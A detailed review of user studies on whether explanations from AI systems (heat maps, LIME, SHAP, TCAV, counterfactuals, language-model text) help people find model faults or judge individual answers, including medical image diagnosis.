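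The researchers couldn't detect blur with any of the attribution methods, even when they knew it was there. A heat map can highlight the background, but it can't show whether the model relies on blur or on what the background contains.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the inspector chooses, such as stripes. It detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms than heat maps, but only when the researchers tested for those concepts by name. The other method ranks training pictures by their influence on a decision, and it worked only if the inspector chose to explain a picture that contained the shortcut.

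The researchers then had 200 people rate dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts, and a control group saw the model's answers without explanations. The table gives median ratings.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
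|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The faulty model's median rating fell below the middle of the scale only among people who had both a warning and TCAV. The researchers call the methods ineffective without a warning, and they are right if the goal is to stop a bad model. But people with explanations rated the faulty model 3, compared with 4 in the control group, and the researchers mark these ratings as statistically significant. Seeing influential training pictures seems to have made people more cautious about every model, while people with SmoothGrad and TCAV rated the faulty model a point below the sound one. A tester who gives a model a 3 has not blocked it, but might well ask for more tests.

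### Plain examples as a competitor

An inspector could also look for faults without an explanation method, by looking at many inputs and the model's answers. Twitter users discovered this way that the site's image-cropping software favoured white people. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, tested how well people can find subtle faults this way.

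The study used two invented animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", each made of eight blocks, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In the training pictures, colour and block shape were also imperfectly correlated with the type of animal. Changing the colour alone flipped 7.1% of the model's answers, and changing the shape flipped 3.9%. Changing the background flipped 2.6%, but in no consistent direction. Participants had to decide whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model, so guessing would be right half the time.

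The 240 participants were online workers with a university degree. They watched training videos and had to pass comprehension tests. Each saw one of three displays:

- A grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confident the model was in either answer.
- Counterfactuals, which show an animal changing step by step as the model's answer moves from one type to the other.
- Automatically discovered concepts, shown as groups of pictures with highlighted regions.

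The counterfactuals came from a network that can run backwards. It turns a picture x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and computes the score wᵀz + b. Adding αw to z raises the score by αwᵀw, and running the network in reverse turns the new list back into a picture. Participants therefore saw exactly how the picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements, after the researchers had excluded 48 people who had copied their answers or misunderstood the task.

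| Attribute | Does the model use it? | Example grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| Average | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals did no better than plain examples overall (p = 0.441). They helped people find the colour bias, which was the hardest to spot in the grid. But they also shifted the background colour slightly, and some people took this as a sign that the background colour mattered. The concepts did much worse than guessing. Many participants expected a relevant feature to light up completely and every time. When a whole animal lit up, they couldn't tell whether its colour, shape or posture was the reason.

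The study didn't test LIME, SHAP or heat maps of single decisions, so it can't show that plain examples beat them. But heat maps have the same difficulty with features that occupy the same pixels. The result also depends on a well-designed grid with a range of pictures sorted by confidence, which is more than users normally see.

Sixt and colleagues avoided asking whether the model was ready for use, because people in their pilot studies had approved models they knew were biased. Both of Adebayo's user studies had that as their main question, so a tester who recommended a faulty model may have noticed the shortcut and decided it was acceptable.

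### Snow, headers and other familiar things

Ribeiro and colleagues had much better results with LIME in 2016. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As intended, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate machine learning course. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

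| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Luck can't account for the second row, because only two students failed to name snow at the end. At worst, 15 changed to the right answer and two changed away from it. But no group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and being asked the same questions again can prompt people to think harder. Twelve students had already found the shortcut from ten pictures without explanations, and more might have found it from fifty.

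The researchers' other experiments used online workers with no training in machine learning. The classifier sorted messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and was 94.0% accurate on test messages from the same source but only 57.3% on web pages about religion. LIME showed that the accuracy fell because the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the messages' headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

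In one experiment, workers chose between this classifier and a version trained without many of the misleading words. The second version scored lower on the test messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone who went by the test score would have picked the wrong one. Most workers picked the second version after seeing explanations of six messages.

The experiment in which workers improved the classifier by marking words for it to ignore ran in three rounds. In the first, ten workers each read ten explained messages. The researchers then passed each retrained classifier to five more workers, and repeated this step once, which produced 250 classifiers. Each classifier took under 11 minutes of human work, and the workers never saw the web pages used to test it. Workers did better when software picked messages whose explanations covered many different words than when it picked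 messages at random.

These tasks suited the workers because the features were familiar. Once an explanation drew attention to a feature, workers needed only common knowledge to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion or that snow is not part of a wolf. Each feature also had a name and its own place in the text or image, unlike blur or the colour of a block animal. Deleting a useful word by mistake did little harm, because the classifier could rely on other words.

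People can't draw on such knowledge with a text detector, because nobody knows from experience whether a word like "contract" suggests a human author. Their success at finding faults in classifiers for religion or wolves is therefore weak evidence that they could find faults in detectors.

### Whether training is enough

Professionals might do better than untrained people with unfamiliar features. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from census data. Five used SHAP. The other six used an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate curves, f₁(age) + f₂(education) + …, and which needs no post-hoc explanation because the software draws each curve. Everyone received a printed tutorial.

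The researchers planted problems in the data and asked questions that led to each one. They gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

| Problem | Data scientists who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Several names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
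| Data from 1994 used for present-day predictions | 10 of 11 |
| Too few errors to guide improvements | 8 of 11 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average. The two that most people caught can be found with general knowledge of data science, without a chart. On the other four, participants noticed a problem in only 11 of 44 chances. The filled-in ages caused an obvious spike at 38 in the charts, and one participant said the reason was unclear but that it "makes sense". Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

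Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. At most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a chart meant, and about half misunderstood it completely, often taking it for the model's prediction. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. Some participants saw charts with the column names rearranged, so that the least important columns appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to mention a suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated their model as ready for use.

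People who had used machine learning for longer generally read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But one participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the ages, while another with four years saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts. Every participant had one of the tools, so the study shows that the charts often failed to help, but not whether people would have found more or fewer faults without them.

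Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, did include a group without explanations. They recruited 43 people with some machine learning experience for two tasks. In one, participants compared a detector of buses and trains with a faulty one that had learned from pictures of cars, vans and trucks, and chose which was more likely to be right. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a detector's answer. Some saw heat maps only while studying example pictures, and others saw them during the test too. The researchers also drew artificial "oracle" maps by simple rules, so that anyone who worked out the rules could tell which model to choose.

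| Heat maps | Choosing a model | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, examples and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, examples and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group's score differed significantly from that of the group without maps after correction for multiple comparisons. Each group had only about six people, too few to show whether the maps caused gains or losses of ten points, the size of LIME's effect. The difference closest to significance was a loss among people who saw SmoothGrad maps during the test. They chose the right model less than half the time (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083). People who saw the same kind of map only with the examples had the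 highest score, which suggests that much of the variation is due to chance.

Im and colleagues say that explanations did help people to describe the models. This is true of the oracle maps in the first task, where 42% of people who saw them mentioned the faulty model's mistakes with cars, compared with 17% of those without maps. Real heat maps didn't help in this way (12.5%). In the blur task, the maps seem to have distracted people from the simple pattern that blurring never made the detector find a bus it hadn't found before. Of those without maps, 83% (five of six) described this pattern, compared with 12.5% (three of 24) of those with real maps. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, although the researchers did not set out to test it.

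Developers did better with a richer set of tools. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (2022), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour with a faulty classifier of ten bird species. In its training pictures, Gila woodpeckers always appeared with a cactus, and pine grosbeaks were all red males, although the females are yellow. The practitioners could view heat maps, count how often the model relied on a named feature such as "cactus", search for pictures that contained it, and read which features an expert would use.

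Two-thirds of the practitioners identified faults. The average was 3.5 faults with a suitable correction, and the best found seven. Some corrections were quite specific, such as treating male and female grosbeaks as separate classes. But the practitioners concentrated on the model's visible errors. They seldom considered that a correct answer might rest on a shortcut, such as water behind a merganser, until the researchers prompted them. Some settled on a cause after looking at very few pictures, and one became convinced that colour explained nearly everything and stopped looking for other faults.

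Experience with image classifiers mattered here too. Some practitioners without it didn't know where to begin and found one fault or none. Yet three of the most experienced found fewer than two, partly because they saw no point in examining which features the model used. Balayn and colleagues had no group that worked without explanations, and the practitioners also had a table of the model's errors, so we can't attribute all of their success to the explanations. The study is still the most realistic of these experiments because the practitioners could follow up a suspicion, though only half of them used the search function to do so.

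### Where the older results stand

Some newer user studies don't measure whether people can find faults. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, added SHAP and two other kinds of chart to a program for building classifiers without code. They tested it with ten novices and ten experts, and at least 80% completed each task, such as producing and interpreting a SHAP explanation. Participants also rated the explanations as useful and accurate. The novices seemed more satisfied than the experts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082).

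Abarca and colleagues conclude that explanations improved people's confidence in the system, but their study had no comparison group without explanations and no planted faults. The data scientists in Kaur's study were also confident, and they missed most of the problems. The 2026 results therefore don't weaken the older ones.

The sheep example from 2025 supports Adebayo's finding that a heat map can't reveal a shortcut that is missing from the picture. Other recent work aims to make inspection depend less on what a person notices. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) deals with unknown shortcuts that vary from picture to picture, and studies whether acting on the regions a model relies on changes its performance. Ravuru and Srivastava's software for text proposes and tests suspicious patterns automatically.

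Such tools could overcome the main weakness of the older experiments, which was that people had to know what to look for. An inexpensive user study can measure whether the tools help inspectors. Sixt and colleagues offer their block animals and example grid as a benchmark for new methods, and estimate that comparing one method with the grid would cost about £1,400.

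## Explanations shown to lay people

In the planted-fault experiments, people judged a whole model. Someone using a classifier usually has to decide only whether to believe a single answer. Whether an explanation helps lay people do this depends largely on what they already know about the subject.

### Judging an image classifier's answers

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether heat maps help people tell a classifier's right labels from its wrong ones. The 320 lay participants were online workers. About half saw photographs from across ImageNet, a standard collection covering 1,000 categories of animals and objects, and the rest saw only photographs of its 120 dog breeds. Each participant saw 30 photographs with the classifier's label and confidence score, and said whether each label was right. The classifier, ResNet-34, labels about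 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly, which is low by today's standards.

One group for each collection saw only the label and the confidence score, which made it a prediction-only baseline. The other groups also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM heat map
- a heat map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score
- a map of the most prominent object, drawn by separate software that takes no account of the classifier
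- the three training photographs from the predicted category that the classifier treats as most similar

The researchers dropped SHAP after a pilot study because its maps were too noisy to be useful. The table gives the percentage of labels that people judged correctly.

| What people saw | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
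| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, heat maps made almost no difference. Similar photographs did best, with a statistically significant lead over Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, which most lay people don't know well, similar photographs and Extremal Perturbation lowered accuracy by about five points compared with the confidence score alone. Grad-CAM lowered it by one point, which was not significant, so the evidence that heat maps do harm on the hard task comes from only one of the two heat-map methods.

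The harm also depends on the mix of photographs. A third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail, and another third were ordinary photographs that it had mislabelled. Someone who answered "no" every time would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score on dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations of the classifier tended to accept more labels, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

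They also recalculated the results for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. On dog breeds, people shown similar photographs now did best, at 82.9%. A simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score reached 81.1%, and people shown heat maps or only the confidence score did worse than the rule. On ImageNet, people shown heat maps scored up to 88.8%, against 84.8% for those shown only the confidence score. The map of the most prominent object, which contains no information about the classifier, also raised accuracy there, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

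Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision took the same ImageNet test. The five shown Grad-CAM maps got 68.0% right, and the six shown similar photographs got 76.7%. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, but the results give no sign that knowing how Grad-CAM works made its maps more useful.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores for heat maps predict how much the maps help people. One score, the image version of the pointing game, counts a hit if the brightest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Another divides the area that the map and the box share by the total area they cover. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between these scores and human accuracy was about 0.2. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on dog breeds, it was between −0.12 and 0.07.

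A developer therefore shouldn't choose a heat map for users based on these scores. But the test was rough, because only about two people judged each photograph with each method. The accuracy for a photograph was usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and such coarse figures weaken any correlation. The calculation also included only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so there were no errors for a map to reveal.

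### When heat maps help people predict a model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a forward simulation test with the parallel group that the Vienna study lacked. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples of a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new pictures shown without explanations. They could look back at the examples, so memory was less of an obstacle than in Hase and Bansal's study. One group studied the examples without heat maps, and another saw placebo maps, which marked whatever stands out in a picture regardless of the classifier.

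In the first of three tasks, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it classified foxes as kit foxes or red foxes, and half of the answers shown were wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after the last round for four of the six methods tested.

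| Maps shown with the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on huskies and wolves is one of the largest benefits any controlled study has measured for heat maps. The gradient method, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave smaller but significant improvements on leaves over all three rounds, and no method helped on foxes. The unrelated maps gave no clear benefit on any task, so the gains came from information about the classifier.

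Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a classifier but not which property of those parts mattered. The rule is easy to guess when a map highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the rule might concern the ear's length, its colour or the shape of its tip. To test this, they used software that approximates human judgements of similarity to compare the highlighted regions of the two classes. Maps were less useful when these regions looked more alike, and the foxes' regions were very similar with every method. Three tasks are few to base a general rule on, but the idea also fits the study by Sixt and colleagues, in which the block animals' colour and shape occupied the same pixels.

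More faithful maps were not more useful. The researchers scored faithfulness by deleting the pixels a map rated highest, and some of the methods that scored best helped people least. Even an accurate map doesn't help people much if they can't work out a rule from it.

### Why people think they understand

People often don't notice that they have failed to work out the rule. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine lending money through a website where an AI system predicted each borrower's risk of default. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with each cell shaded red or blue according to its Shapley value. Participants could load more requests, or change the details of an invented borrower and see the new prediction. Forty people,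 mostly students, took part under supervision by video call, and 107 online workers with university degrees took part alone. Most had no practical experience of AI.

Participants repeatedly rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. The table gives the average after each stage.

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
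| Wrote down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicted the model's output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9. People had learned something, but much less than they believed. Online participants gave a lower rating at the end than they had before seeing any explanation.

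In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices, and rate their understanding lower after trying to explain how the devices work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. One cause is that people who can name a system's parts tend to assume they know how the parts work together. People also don't notice what is missing from their explanations, because it is hard to say what a complete one would contain. A gap in factual knowledge, such as not being able to name the capital of Peru, is obvious.

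Shapley values make the first mistake more likely because they include interactions between features in a single number per feature. Suppose a model predicts a 60% risk of default for self-employed people in rural areas and 20% for everyone else. If the four combinations of job and location are equally common, the average risk is 30%. For a self-employed borrower in a rural area, each feature has a Shapley value of +15 points. For a self-employed borrower in a town, self-employment still has a value of +5 points, although the model predicts the same 20% risk for an employee in that town. A user who sees both explanations will probably conclude that self-employment always raises the risk, which is wrong even though both explanations are correct by the definition of a Shapley value.

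One participant remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, but missed that another feature, such as gender, also affected the prediction. Some wrongly assumed that having more dependants always moved the risk in the same direction, and called the model illogical when they found an exception.

People lowered their ratings after seeing how many of the model's outputs they had predicted wrongly, but not after just making the predictions. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings only in the supervised group, who spent much longer on it. Outside a study, lay users seldom get such test results. A teacher who wrongly accuses a student, for example, may never find out and so may stay confident.

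Disappointment with a low score on a hard test might explain part of the final drop. Chromik and colleagues also had no group that took the test without explanations. The online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 from the predictions alone, so SHAP added to an existing illusion.

Many users don't study explanations closely. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had online participants predict whether university students would drop out, then see an AI system's suggestion and decide again. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who received it missed it. That figure overstates how careless people are, because everyone in that case already agreed with the AI, and the researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. But in 44.8% of all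 cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

Participants' accuracy still rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, almost matching the AI's accuracy of 73%. But the participants included 72 people who saw suggestions without explanations, so the increase isn't evidence that explanations helped.

### False trust in language-model explanations

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which lay people find much easier to read than a heat map. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) tested whether such explanations help people recognise wrong answers. The model DeepSeek R1 answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were five groups of 25 online workers who had finished high school, so they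 could follow an argument but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

One group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace (the long text it generates before answering), and the third saw a summary of that trace. The last two groups also saw an explanation that another language model wrote afterwards. The fourth group's explanation gave only arguments that the answer was right, and the fifth group's gave arguments for and against it.

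The researchers define false trust as the number of wrong answers that people judged correct, divided by the total number they judged correct. This differs from overreliance, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. The table gives all figures as percentages. "Rated helpful" is the share of explanations that people said helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements | Rated helpful |
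|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.1 | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 57.5 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |

People rated the one-sided argument most helpful, but it was the worst format for exposing wrong answers. Their odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with it as with the two-sided format, which gave arguments for and against (p = 0.017). The explanation people liked best also served them badly in Vienna. Higher ratings didn't always go with worse results, though, because people rated the two-sided format second most helpful and it was the best at exposing wrong answers.

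False trust, as Palod and colleagues define it, was highest in the group that saw only answers, although their introduction says that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with showing no explanation. The one-sided explanation made people accept more wrong answers, but it also made them accept many more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted were wrong. Overreliance is the better measure here because false trust can fall even as people accept more errors.

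The evidence for the two-sided format is also modest. People who saw it accepted wrong answers about seven points less often than people who saw only the answer, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.156). Its advantage in overall accuracy was significant in one analysis (p = 0.032) but not in a direct comparison of the percentages, and the researchers ran 15 such tests without correcting for their number. Reasoning traces led to equally accurate judgements overall, though people who saw them accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

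An example in the paper suggests why arguing both sides doesn't help more. The model had solved an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer listed mistakes someone might make with such a problem, such as getting a sign wrong. The solution contained none of these mistakes, but a reader who can't do the integral couldn't know that.

### Explanations that people can check

An explanation is useful to a lay person when it lets them check the answer with less effort than doing the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations rarely improve individual decisions otherwise. Its main example is a maze. If software reports only that there is a way out, a person must trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. This check can confirm that there is a way out but can't rule it out, since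 another route may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

Highlighted text can work in the same way. If a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But if a program labels a film review positive and highlights a few words of praise, the reader can't confirm the label from those words, because the rest of the review may be scathing.

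Fok gives two reasons why feature attributions seldom allow such a check. A model can make a wrong decision for a believable reason, so a sensible explanation doesn't confirm the answer. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. Someone who notices the bad reason may then reject a correct answer, and still has to do the task from scratch. A faithful account of the model's reasoning doesn't solve either problem, though it may be more useful for inspection.

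The paper lists 29 tests from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did so even without explanations. Fok sorted the tests after the results were known, so the list can suggest the rule but not prove it. Doing better than either alone is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could improve someone's decisions without making them better than the AI's.

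Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea by varying how much effort an explanation saved people in checking the AI's answer. In five experiments, 731 online workers chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. In the first experiment, half of the participants saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. The route made no difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares. The researchers had expected a reduction on medium mazes too, so the effort saved may have to be large before people change their behaviour.

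Checking a suggested route before solving the maze can save much more time in a large maze than in a small one. Let d be the time needed to solve the maze, v the time needed to check the route, and e the share of suggestions that are wrong. Someone who checks first and solves the maze only when the check fails spends v + e × d on average, which saves time if v is below (1 − e) × d. If a fifth of the suggestions are wrong and a large maze takes 60 seconds to solve and 10 to check, checking first takes 22 seconds on average and saves 38. With the same error rate, if a small maze takes 8 seconds to solve and 5 to check, checking first saves only 1.4 seconds on average.

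Accepting every suggestion is quick, so people also need a reason to care about errors. In the later experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that overreliance fell as the payment for correct answers rose. It also fell more when the explanation was easy to check. For example, a route drawn through the maze is easier to check than written directions such as "left, up, right", which people must trace one step at a time.

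This account fits much of the evidence from image classifiers. A person can quickly compare a photograph of a bird with three pictures of lorikeets and see that the colours don't match. People can't do this with two similar dog breeds unless they know which details to compare, and lay people judging skin lesions have the same problem. A teacher can't check a text detector's highlighted words at all. The account fits less well with the finding that heat maps raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, since a heat map doesn't show whether a label is correct.

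The explanations in the maze experiments also had an advantage over real ones. The researchers drew the routes themselves, and whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Software that explains real classifiers can't guarantee that every wrong answer will have a visibly flawed explanation. A developer who wants to show explanations to lay people would therefore need to test them on the classifier's actual mistakes, and compare how many mistakes people accept with and without the explanations.

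## Explanations in medical image diagnosis

Doctors can check some explanations that lay people can't. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous because its border is irregular, a dermatologist can examine the border and knows that harmless moles sometimes have irregular borders too. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians to see whether medical knowledge protects people when an AI system gives a wrong diagnosis and explains it. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, and the 2025 preprint gives the detailed figures.

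### Two tasks and four displays

Each lay participant judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Half of the photographs in the pool showed melanomas, and half showed dark skin. The classifier classified ten of the 12 correctly, which is close to its real accuracy of 85%. Participants first read a guide to the warning signs of melanoma, answered practice questions and saw instructions about the AI and its explanations. They therefore knew a little more than someone who downloads a skin-checking app.

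The physicians had a much harder task. For each of 12 photographs, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, using software that autocompleted the names of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma. A different classifier was right about 79% of the time, but only because the researchers chose photographs to produce this rate. In the researchers' own tests, its accuracy averaged 48% over the four conditions. The physicians therefore probably gained more from this classifier than they would in a clinic.

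Xu and colleagues assigned each person at random to one of four displays:

- the prediction and the classifier's confidence, with no further explanation
- a Grad-CAM heat map
- three training photographs with the predicted label that the classifier treats as similar
- a few lines of text from GPT-4V, a language model that can also process pictures

In half of the conditions, people decided unaided and then again with the AI's help. In the other half, they saw the AI's answer from the start and then reconsidered with it hidden.

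The researchers produced the text by giving GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's answer, and asking it to explain the diagnosis using signs visible in the picture. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's internals, so its text was not an account of how the classifier worked, and the signs it mentions may have played no part in the decision. It produced arguments for wrong answers as readily as for right ones, and its text resembles the one-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested. The text's effect on people is therefore poor evidence about the effects of heat maps, LIME or SHAP.

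### Lay people followed the text in both directions

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, but they would have scored 83.3% by accepting every answer it gave. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with each display.

| What people saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
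| Similar photographs | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text produced the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. The group that saw only the prediction also lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong, so the text added 6.5 points to the 21.1-point loss that press coverage of the study has concentrated on. Neither that difference (p = 0.108) nor the text's 4.8-point advantage when the AI was right (p = 0.183) is statistically significant.

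The evidence is stronger when the two differences are combined. The change in accuracy differed between photographs the AI got right and those it got wrong by 34.5 points when people saw the text, and by 23.2 points when they saw only the prediction. This difference of 11.3 points is significant (p = 0.032), so the text probably made people follow the AI more closely. The task has only two possible answers, so anyone who moves away from the right answer on a photograph the AI got wrong moves to the AI's answer.

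Whether the text is worth showing depends on how often the classifier is right and how much harm its errors do. Suppose 1,000 people each check one photograph with a classifier that is right 833 times. Based on the table, adding the text to the prediction would produce about 40 more correct decisions when the classifier was right and about 11 fewer when it was wrong, a net gain of about 29. If people responded in the same way to a less accurate classifier, this gain would disappear if its accuracy were below about 58%. The benefit would also disappear if accepting a wrong prediction did about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is quite possible if the error leaves a melanoma untreated.

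The AI raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points and on melanomas by 0.5 points, which is no measurable change. For the public, this would mean fewer unnecessary worries and appointments, but hardly any more cancers found. The overall gain could also differ outside the study, because far fewer than half of the moles people worry about are melanomas.

Three dermatologists rated how accurate and how informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people still gained about 11 points more from text than from a heat map. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was rated highly, they lost 12 points more with text than with a heat map (p = 0.033). These are two of many comparisons, with no correction for multiple testing, but they suggest that lay people couldn't tell a good written explanation from a bad one, and that a well-written explanation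 of a wrong answer can do a lot of harm.

In one example, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and the participants had just read about it in the guide. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V's text seldom invented signs, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A reader who looks for such a sign in the photograph may well find it, and will then be more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

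### Heat maps changed very little

Lay people did about as well with the heat map as with the prediction alone. With the heat map, they scored 0.9 points higher when the AI was right and 0.7 points lower when it was wrong. Its overall advantage was 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +4, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Nguyen and colleagues found much the same with photographs of everyday objects.

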